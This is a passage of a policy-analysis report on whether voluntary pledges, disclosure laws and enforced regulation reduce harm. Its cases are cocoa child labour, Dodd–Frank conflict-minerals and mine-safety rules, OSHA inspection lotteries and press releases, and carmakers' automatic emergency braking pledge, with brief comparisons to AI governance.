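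Unlike a statute, a contract also covers only the companies that sign it and the factories they admit to using. Barrett and colleagues estimated that Bangladesh had perhaps as many as 3,000 subcontracting factories outside the Accord, the Alliance and the National Initiative. At one they visited, the owner showed them plans for a complete fire-safety system. He had obtained the plans to join a trade association and admitted that he had installed none of the system. In 2026, International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* acknowledged that even among the factories the Accord covers, hundreds had yet to finish their safety repairs. It also mentioned fires at a garment factory and a chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, where at least 16 people died because the exits were locked.

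## Human-rights pledges: child labour in cocoa and the law on conflict minerals

The clothing companies in Bangladesh at least knew the addresses of most of their factories. A chocolate company buys beans from traders who have mixed the harvests of many small farms, and a phone maker may be several suppliers away from the mine that produced its tin. In both industries, campaigners wanted the companies at the end of the supply chain to prevent abuses at the start. The chocolate companies made a voluntary pledge, while the US Congress passed a law on minerals. Researchers have measured harm to people in both cases, which is unusual in this field.

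### Principles that bind no company

The main non-binding standard on companies and human rights is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states should protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The central task for companies is human rights due diligence, which means looking for abuses connected with their business (including at their suppliers), acting on what they find, checking whether this worked and reporting on it. Governments can write these steps into law, but no UN body penalises companies that ignore the principles.

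Research on the principles mostly covers policies. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, for example, scores large companies mainly on what they publish about their commitments and procedures. Like the scores for the White House AI promises, it measures documented compliance. An effect on abuses would be hard to detect anyway, because the principles apply to every company and there is no outside group for comparison.

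Members of the UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and file regular progress reports. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2015) compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010. After adjusting for the factors that lead companies to join, they found that members did better only on superficial measures and did worse on costly, fundamental ones. They measured performance using ratings of companies' conduct rather than counts of people harmed.

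### Four deadlines in cocoa

In 2001, after reports of child slavery on West African cocoa farms, Congressman Eliot Engel proposed an amendment to fund a "no child slavery" label for chocolate sold in the United States. After Senator Tom Harkin became involved, the amendment was replaced by the Harkin–Engel Protocol, which the eight largest chocolate companies signed. *The Cocoa Protocol (Harkin-Engel Protocol)*, from the campaign site Slave Free Chocolate, describes it as a watered-down substitute. The Protocol had no legal force, but Engel threatened to reintroduce legislation if the companies missed their deadlines, according to Wikipedia's *Harkin–Engel Protocol*.

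The companies promised a public system for certifying that cocoa was grown without the worst forms of child labour. "Worst forms" is a term from an International Labour Organization convention and covers slavery, trafficking and work likely to harm a child's health or safety, but not light chores on the family farm. Harkin told the Senate that the agreement was not perfect but set a finite timetable for building something that had never existed (Congressional Record (2002)).

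| Deadline | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2005 | Standards for certifying cocoa | Missed |
| July 2008 | Certification covering half of the cocoa-growing areas in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire | No independently verified system in time |
| End of 2010 | Independently verified certification across both countries' cocoa sectors | Missed |
| 2020 | 70% fewer children in the worst forms of child labour | Hazardous child labour more common than in 2008/09 |

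Before the first deadline, the industry assured the public that it would finish the standards on time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chocolate/Cocoa Industry Provides Progress Report on Responsible Cocoa Farming*. On the day of the deadline, the two lawmakers and the industry issued a joint statement headed "Protocol Work Continues" (Harkin and Engel (2005), in *Joint Statement*). A later oversight report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives*, called the Protocol a catalyst for action but found the industry still far from its 2010 target.

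The first three deadlines were for building a certification system, so the companies could have met them all without taking any children out of dangerous work. Only the 2020 target was for reducing harm. It came from a 2010 framework, which the International Cocoa Initiative, a foundation set up under the Protocol, quotes in its summary of the later survey. When the companies missed a deadline, they faced criticism and a new deadline, but Congress never passed the labelling law.

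### Child labour and a growing harvest

The US Department of Labor paid NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to measure progress. In 2018/19 NORC surveyed 2,809 heads of household and 5,552 children in the cocoa-growing areas of both countries, along with schools, communities and cocoa sheds, according to PAEPARD (2020), a blog on agricultural research. NORC compared the results with Tulane University's surveys from 2008/09 and 2013/14. Surveying a sample of households avoids much of the reporting effect, because researchers don't depend on complaints. But years of awareness campaigns may have taught parents to hide child labour, which would make the later figures too low.

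The first two rows of the table cover children aged 5 to 17 in farming households. The 2018/19 rates come from Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production*. The earlier rates are the 2018/19 rates minus the rises of 14 and 13 percentage points given in Norvan Reports.

| | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in child labour in cocoa | About 31% | 45% |
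| Children in hazardous child labour in cocoa | About 30% | 43% |
| Farming households that grow cocoa | 58% | 86% |
| Cocoa output | 1.89 million tonnes | 3.05 million tonnes |

In 2018/19 the rate of child labour in cocoa was 38% in Côte d'Ivoire and 55% in Ghana. It involved about 1.56 million children, 1.48 million of them in hazardous work. The most common hazards were sharp tools (36% of children), heavy loads (29%) and agricultural chemicals (24%), according to NORC's *Child Labor in Cocoa Production in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana* (2020). Many of these children were therefore doing work that could injure or poison them, though most were not slaves of the kind that had prompted the label. School attendance rose over the same ten years, from 58% to 80% in Côte d'Ivoire and from 89% to 96% in Ghana, so many children evidently combined school with farm work.

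The growth of cocoa farming could explain the whole increase in child labour. Output rose by 62%, and far more households took up the crop (ConfectioneryNews, *NORC final report released*, 2020). A rough calculation suggests that the risk to a child in a cocoa-growing household barely changed. If all the children working in cocoa came from households that grew it, and those households had as many children as others, then about 53% of the children in cocoa-growing households were in child labour in 2008/09 (31 divided by 58) and about 52% in 2018/19 (45 divided by 86).

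NORC's own findings are consistent with this. NORC's *Child Labor Grows in Certain Areas of Cocoa Production* (2020) reports that the rate stayed stable in areas that already produced a lot of cocoa and rose in areas that produced less. NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) also reports no significant increase over the last five years of the period, and NORC thinks this may be a sign that programmes against child labour were working.

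The objection is a good answer to the claim that the pledge made child labour worse, but the pledge still missed its target. A 70% cut from 30% would have left 9% of children in hazardous work, but the actual figure was nearly five times that. Even among cocoa-growing households alone, the rate should have fallen to about 16%, and it stayed near 50%.

A second NORC study, done for the industry's World Cocoa Foundation, found less child labour where companies ran programmes, according to Kakaoforum's *NORC publishes new study on child labor in the cocoa growing areas*. This is some evidence that the programmes work. But companies choose where to run them, and they may prefer well-organised communities with good roads and schools, where child labour would be lower anyway. If the programmes do work, the pledge's main failure may have been reaching too few villages. The surveys can't show what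 would have happened without the Protocol, because all the largest buyers signed it.

### A disclosure law that became a boycott

Section 1502 of the Dodd–Frank Act, a US financial reform law of July 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. Armed groups in eastern Congo were making money from the mines, mostly by taxing miners illegally. Congress hoped that exposing companies' purchases would cut off this income and so reduce the violence.

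Like California's SB 53, section 1502 mainly requires disclosure. A company listed in the United States must find out whether its products need any of the four minerals, inquire where they came from and, if they may have come from the region, investigate whether the minerals benefited armed groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, finished the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The law never banned purchases from Congo, and a company could buy even from a mine held by a militia, provided it reported this.

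Many companies stopped buying from the region long before the first reports were due. Congo supplied a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, so it was easier to buy elsewhere than to trace a bag of ore back to its mine. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Then large electronics companies, including Apple, HP and Dell, stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals had no links to the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin stopped buying there. Chinese buyers kept buying, but at a heavy discount.

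About 785,000 people worked in small-scale mining in eastern Congo before the law. The first harm was their loss of income, which researchers have linked to other harms.

### More fighting around the gold mines

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, were the first to measure the law's effect on violence. They explain their results with the idea of a stationary bandit. An armed group that controls a tin mine for years has a reason to keep some order, since it can't keep taxing miners it has robbed of everything or driven away. When buyers turned away the tin, there was little left to tax, and the group could then loot nearby villages or fight another group for a gold mine. Gold was still worth controlling because it is easy to smuggle, and much of it goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, outside the law's reach.

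Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and with data up to 2015. They divided eastern Congo into its 70 territories and recorded whether each had seen a battle, looting, a riot or an attack on civilians in each month from 2004. They compared the change after July 2010 in the 27 territories most exposed to the law with the change in the other 43, adjusting for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence nearby.

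| In affected territories with the average number of gold mines | Change in monthly probability |
|---|---|
| Battles | 44% higher |
| Looting | 51% higher |
| Violence against civilians | 28% higher |

These figures depend on how many gold mines a territory had. Every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly probability of a battle. The average affected territory had 46.8 gold mines, which implies an increase of 5.6 points, or 44% of the earlier probability of 12.7%. When Stoop and colleagues estimated the effect for the average affected territory directly, only the increases in battles and riots were significant, and only at the 10% level. The evidence that violence rose around gold mines is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it rose everywhere the law applied. There was also weak evidence that looting fell as the number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines increased.

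### Infant deaths near the other mines

Gold kept selling, so the loss of income was worst around the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) examined whether more babies died there. They studied 7,697 infants born between 2007 and 2012, using a survey in which mothers gave the dates of their children's births and deaths.

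The affected villages were inside the zone targeted by the law and within 20 kilometres of one of these mines. Parker and colleagues compared them with villages near similar mines outside the zone and with villages inside the zone but farther from a mine. Infant mortality had followed similar trends in all three groups before the law. The researchers estimate that it then rose in the affected villages from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of 143%.

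Further results support lost income as the cause. Infant mortality didn't rise near gold mines, which were not boycotted, but it did rise near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that no armed group had controlled. Some evidence also suggests that mothers in the affected villages obtained less health care for their babies, including fewer mosquito nets. Infant mortality fell near the same kinds of mines outside the zone, where miners benefited from rising world prices.

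The estimate is probably less exact than it looks. The survey shifted each village's location by up to 10 kilometres to protect people's privacy, so some villages may be in the wrong group. The estimate also includes the effect of the Congolese president's ban, which Parker and colleagues consider a response to the American law. But even half of the estimated increase would be a disaster. Parker and colleagues calculate that, to make up for it, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events near each infant's village in the infant's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants had that many nearby.

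### Did the law work later?

Supporters of the law reply that the damage was temporary. Koch and Kinsbergen (2018), in *Exaggerating unintended effects?*, argue that critics overstated the law's unintended effects. The dispute is over how long the boycott lasted and how far it reached. The Enough Project, a campaign group that had lobbied for the law, points out that inspectors had validated 495 Congolese mines as conflict-free by December 2017. It also cites Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil-society leader who signed a critical open letter in 2014 but later joined a coalition warning against suspending the law. Validated mines could sell to American companies again, so income may have recovered in some places, but the number of validated mines doesn't show whether violence fell.

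*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence in the law's favour. It found that companies bought more from certified smelters once the reports began, especially when many people downloaded their reports. Conflicts in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. In eastern Congo, conflicts became less common where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were concentrated, but there was weak evidence that they increased around gold mines.

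Baik and colleagues' comparison starts in 2010, however, so nearly all of their "before" period falls after the law had passed. Suppose an area had 100 violent events a year before the law, 150 during the boycott and 98 once the reports began. Violence would have fallen by 35% since the boycott, but by only 2% since before the law. A recovery from harm the law had caused would therefore look much the same in their data as a benefit from the reporting system, though they may be right that the system helped.

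Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues make this criticism in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026) and use July 2004 to June 2010 as their baseline. With data up to 2022, they found no reduction in violence, which had spread among territories with gold mines and had not changed significantly in those with the other three minerals. A new local monitoring group was the only source for 6% of recorded violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% a year later. Because better recording can raise the count, they relied mainly on whether a territory had any violence in a given month, a measure less affected by recording than the total number of events.

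The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which evaluates federal programmes for Congress, had reached the same conclusion in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The two analyses use the same data, period and basic method, so they aren't independent results. The SEC objected that GAO had inferred causes its statistics couldn't establish and had blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the act. GAO made some changes, but they didn't materially alter its findings.

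Enforcement was also weak. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their investigations. Of the companies that did investigate in 2023, an estimated 62% reported that they couldn't determine where their minerals came from. A company can comply with the law by reporting this every year. The poor long-term results are therefore weak evidence of what a strictly enforced law would have done. Strict enforcement could hardly have prevented the early harm, though, because companies left before there was a rule to enforce.

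Minerals were also only one cause of the conflict. Armed groups fight over land and political power too, and some began trading charcoal, cannabis or palm oil when their mining income fell. Even a law that ended all their income from mining might have left most of the violence in place.

### Due-diligence laws in Europe

Newer laws require companies to do more than disclose. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses in their operations and supply chains. Courts can order a company to improve its plan, and victims can sue for damages. The first ruling on the substance of a plan came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its own. Germany's law took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country and a year later for those with at least 1,000. A federal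 agency enforces it and can impose fines, although in 2025 the government proposed ending the reporting duty and limiting fines to serious breaches.

The European Union adopted a similar directive in 2024 and then cut it back before any company had to comply. The amended version applies from July 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It can't have a measurable effect on abuses in 2026, except through companies that prepare early. Early preparation can include dropping suppliers in poor countries, as happened under section 1502.

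For France and Germany, the available record consists mostly of plans, company reports, complaints and lawsuits. These show that the laws have changed what companies write and given victims a route to court, but not whether fewer workers are injured or fewer children work. The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from California, which requires companies to disclose how they check for abuses at their suppliers. Guoman She's faculty page at HKU Business School summarises her finding that companies covered by the law checked their suppliers more and that the suppliers' human-rights performance improved. The effects were stronger for companies under pressure from campaigners and socially conscious shareholders. This is encouraging for disclosure laws, but a supplier's performance rating can improve because the supplier has written a better policy.

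Germany's 1,000-employee threshold would allow a better test. Researchers could compare injuries at factories that supply German companies just above the threshold with injuries at factories that supply companies just below it. Many factories will supply both, which would hide part of any effect. Someone would also have to collect the injury records first.

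## Workplace and mine safety: what enforced law did to injury rates

American employers must follow safety rules whether or not they have promised to, and inspectors can arrive unannounced and fine them. Injuries are also common enough to measure, with a reported 4 million workers hurt or made ill by their jobs in 2007. Workplace safety is therefore the best available evidence of what enforced law can achieve.

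The studies measure the effect of enforcement, though, not of the law as a whole. Inspected and uninspected workplaces were subject to the same rules, so the difference in their injury rates is the effect of inspection. Nobody has measured what would happen to injuries if the rules disappeared.

### A lottery in California

About half of all safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, though the inspections didn't cause them. Comparing a workplace with its own past creates the opposite error, because it makes inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a plant that averages ten injuries a year has 16 in a bad year, gets an inspection, and goes back to ten. The inspection seems to have cut injuries by 38%, although the plant has only returned to its average.

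From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Random selection avoids the self-selection that complicates studies of voluntary codes such as Responsible Care, because managers could not choose whether their workplace was selected.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 others, each matched to an inspected one by industry, region and, as closely as possible, number of employees. In testimony to Congress that June, Levine reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years. If both percentages are right, the average cost per injury also fell by about 18%, which suggests that inspections prevented more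 of the severe injuries.

The researchers avoided mistaking changes in reporting for changes in injuries by counting workers' compensation claims instead of relying on the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA, the federal regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

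Levine and his colleagues also looked for job losses and found none. Their best estimate was a 2.7% rise in employment after an inspection, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker, since the interval ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

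The study is slightly less rigorous than a true randomised trial. A review by the Department of Labor rated its evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery and lost. They used similar uninspected firms for comparison, a few of which may have won the lottery but never received a visit. The inspected and uninspected firms had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a serious bias less likely. The sample also covered only single-site firms in hazardous industries in one state.

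### The federal lottery

A larger test came from OSHA's targeting programme. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces and listed those with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces the office would visit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used these lotteries and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work for at least a day) over five years, a fall of 9%.

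The close match with California's 9.4% is partly luck, because other estimates from the same programme vary a lot.

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures, chosen workplaces | Workplaces the lottery chose and those it didn't, over four years | 3% |
| Arnold Ventures, inspected workplaces | The same, adjusted for chosen workplaces that got no visit | 4% |
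| Johnson and colleagues, chosen workplaces | Workplaces the lottery chose and those it didn't, over five years | 3.5% |
| Johnson and colleagues, per inspection | The estimated effect of an actual visit | 9% |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for the main target list | 20% |

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, calls the results of the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because they narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

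Much of the gap between 3.5% and 9% arises because the lottery didn't fully determine which workplaces were inspected. According to the appendix by Johnson and colleagues, 78% of the chosen workplaces had received an inspection under the programme by the end of the fifth year, but so had 28% of the others. Being chosen therefore raised the share inspected by only 50 percentage points, so a 3.5% difference between the groups implies an effect of roughly 7% per inspection.

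Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a broader definition of injury. Their 20% estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off, which had unusually high injury rates, and they note that most earlier studies found little or no effect. The safest reading of the federal lottery is probably an effect between 4% and 9% per inspection.

Even an effect of this size was hard to detect in a sample of 13,251 workplaces. Those that the lottery passed over averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, which implies around 61,000 a year across the sample. The results provide little evidence about whether inspections prevent disasters. If one workplace in 10,000 had a disaster each year, the sample would have had only one or two a year, far too few to show an effect. Disasters also require different precautions, such as those in the process-safety rules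 for chemical plants.

### Inspectors have to turn up

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). If they visited a different 1% every year and each visit cut injuries by 9% for five years, about 5% of workplaces would benefit at any time, and total injuries would be about 0.45% lower. Visiting the most dangerous workplaces first prevents more injuries, but the law's measured effect still depends heavily on the number of inspectors.

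Fear of an inspection could also reduce injuries at workplaces that inspectors never visit. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs for OSHA's target lists. Being just above the main cut-off raised the chance of an inspection that year or the next by 31 percentage points. Among workplaces that the lottery didn't choose, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries than those just below.

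This is a weak test of deterrence, because OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cut-offs also changed from year to year, so employers could hardly have predicted which side they would fall on. A company that knows it faces an inspection may well behave differently.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Past injury rates are a poorer guide, since a workplace with a bad record may already have improved. A regulator of frontier AI would have less need for such methods, because it could regularly inspect all of the dozen or so developers.

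### One press release and 210 inspections

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA didn't announce the cut-offs, so employers couldn't easily aim to stay below them.

The cut-off created a natural experiment. A factory with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the second was likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces and found that publicity about one employer led others to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Targeted federal inspections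 cost an average of $3,400 each in the 2000s, so 210 of them would have cost about $714,000.

The exact number of inspections needed to match one press release should be treated with caution. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gave a lower figure of "at least 40", which it called conservative. It found that a press release reduced violations by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Even at 40 inspections, a press release would be a very cheap way to reduce violations.

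Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about how their workers would respond. In the draft, compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, including at non-union workplaces. Workers there could use news of a neighbouring employer's violations to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

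This kind of publicity still depends on enforcement, because an inspector must first find the violations and the agency must impose a penalty. It also depends on naming the company, which California will not do in its planned summaries of AI incidents.

### Mine safety in financial reports

Section 1503 of the Dodd–Frank Act requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records, which cover violations of federal mine-safety law, were already publicly available elsewhere.

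*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered and so didn't have to include safety information in financial reports. Both groups were subject to the same mine-safety law and inspections. The information was already public, so any effect of the reporting requirement had to come from printing it where investors would read it.

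At the mines covered by the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Woody reports these figures in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, citing a working paper that covered 151 registered owners. In a conference version of the paper, Christensen and colleagues reported a fall of about 11% in both.

This evidence is weaker than that from the inspection trials because mines were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Any other pressure that fell more heavily on registered owners after 2010 would look like an effect of disclosure. Labour productivity fell along with injury rates, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. That makes it more plausible that mines changed how they worked and didn't just record fewer injuries.

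Publishing facts that were already public most likely helped because few investors had looked for them. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before the mine can fix it. A company worth $5 billion would lose $19.5 million. Such losses gave executives who had left citations to the mine's manager a reason to care about them.

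The mine rule contrasts sharply with the conflict minerals rule, although both mainly require disclosure. A mine owner controls the hazards it reports, so making the mine safer may be the cheapest way to improve its report. An electronics company had little control over a militia in Congo, but it could improve its report by buying minerals elsewhere. The mine rule also used government inspectors' findings, whereas the minerals rule relied on companies' own inquiries about distant suppliers.

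### The voluntary counterpart

OSHA also runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, which it established in 1982 to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Members submit to an initial review and report their injury rates every year. In return, OSHA exempts them from routine inspections, though it still inspects after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

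OSHA officials pointed out that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages, but firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in. Levine illustrated the problem with 100 hypothetical firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect on safety. After two years, 30 of them are by chance 20% below their industry's average, 40 are at the average and 30 are 20% above it. Only the first 30 can join. The members appear to have cut their injuries by a fifth, although the 100 firms as a group have not improved.

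The reported rates were also unreliable. At 35% of the sites it could check, GAO found that the rate the site reported differed from the one OSHA noted on its visit. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

OSHA also did not reliably remove members that no longer qualified. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites remain members until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal accidents. Another site stayed in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

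OSHA had paid the polling company Gallup to evaluate the programme, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers. GAO concluded that the study couldn't show whether the programme worked, which isn't evidence that it failed. Some employees credited it with fixing hazards they had complained about for years. In August 2009 OSHA's acting head ordered changes to how regional offices ran the programme, set out in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009).

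OSHA could remove unsafe members by running the program better, but it still wouldn't know whether joining made a workplace safer. Regional officials had told GAO that they lacked the staff for much more growth. Given that shortage, OSHA could have tested the program's effect by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing early entrants with those still waiting, much as Boudreau later did with safety committees in Bangladesh.

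## Automatic emergency braking: a promise by carmakers ahead of the rule

In March 2016, 20 carmakers finalised a promise to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new light vehicles for the US market by the production year that began in September 2022. The equipment uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. All 20 kept the promise, which is much easier to check than the results of OSHA's voluntary programme.

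### Twenty companies and a yearly count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, brokered the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. Ten companies joined in September 2015 and ten more by the following March. Together they had more than 99% of the US market, according to IIHS (2016).

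Each company promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds. Companies had two more years for vehicles with manual gearboxes and three more for heavier vans and pickups, up to 10,000 pounds. The system had to warn the driver and slow the vehicle by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would pass.

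The companies reported their figures each year to a public docket in a standard format, and the nonprofit Consumer Reports helped monitor them. The table shows the percentage of light vehicles with the promised brakes in production years ending in August. It combines NHTSA figures for 2017 to 2019 with figures from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

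| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
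| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
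| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

Across all 20 companies, the share rose from about 30% in 2017 to about half in 2018. Companies could stop reporting once they reached 95%, so IIHS reused earlier figures for some later years. A company could therefore have fallen back below 95% without anyone noticing. Honda fell below 95% in 2022 because of supply problems, but it kept reporting.

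The counts have other weaknesses. The companies themselves attested that their systems met the standard. NHTSA first put BMW's 2017 figure at 58%, but its table two years later put it at 28%. Jaguar Land Rover was counted at zero because it hadn't reported that its brakes met the promised standard, though Consumer Reports found them as standard on every 2021 model. Its jump to 60% may therefore be partly due to a change in reporting.

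### The effect of the brakes and the effect of the promise

IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes, while a warning alone cuts them by more than a quarter, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with automatic braking, which would make the systems look more effective than they are, but this could hardly explain all of a 50% reduction.

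In 2016 IIHS estimated that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. By 2020 it had raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. Part of the increase came from raising the assumed effect of the brakes from 40% to 50%, which alone would bring the first estimate to 35,000 crashes and 15,000 injuries. The rest must come from other assumptions, such as how many vehicles would have the brakes.

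Estimating what would have happened without the promise is harder. Suppose a company fits the brakes to 95% of a million cars and would have fitted them to 80% anyway. The promise then added the brakes to 150,000 cars, and it accounts for only about 16% of the crashes that the company's brakes prevent. IIHS's announcements don't give the share of vehicles it assumed would have had the brakes anyway.

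That share was probably large. Mercedes and Tesla had nearly finished fitting the brakes by the first count, which covered cars built from September 2016. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, so many of those cars must have had the brakes in their designs before the promise. The counts began only after the promise, so nobody can use them to check whether fitting then sped up.

Safety ratings also gave carmakers a reason to install the brakes. In December 2015 NHTSA announced that it would include them in its five-star ratings from model year 2018. According to TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026), carmakers covet high ratings because many buyers consider them. Companies built most of their 2018 models the year Nissan's installation rate rose from 14% to 78% and Toyota's from 56% to 90%. Both companies had made the promise and wanted good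 ratings, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed to the increase.

Pedestrian detection is a useful comparison because the promise didn't include it. By late 2018 about a third of models had more advanced functions such as pedestrian detection, and by 2023 Consumer Reports said that automatic braking on new vehicles typically included it. IIHS had made it a condition of its safety awards. Carmakers evidently fit a good deal of safety equipment to improve ratings and sales, although pedestrian detection was easier to add once a car had the sensors.

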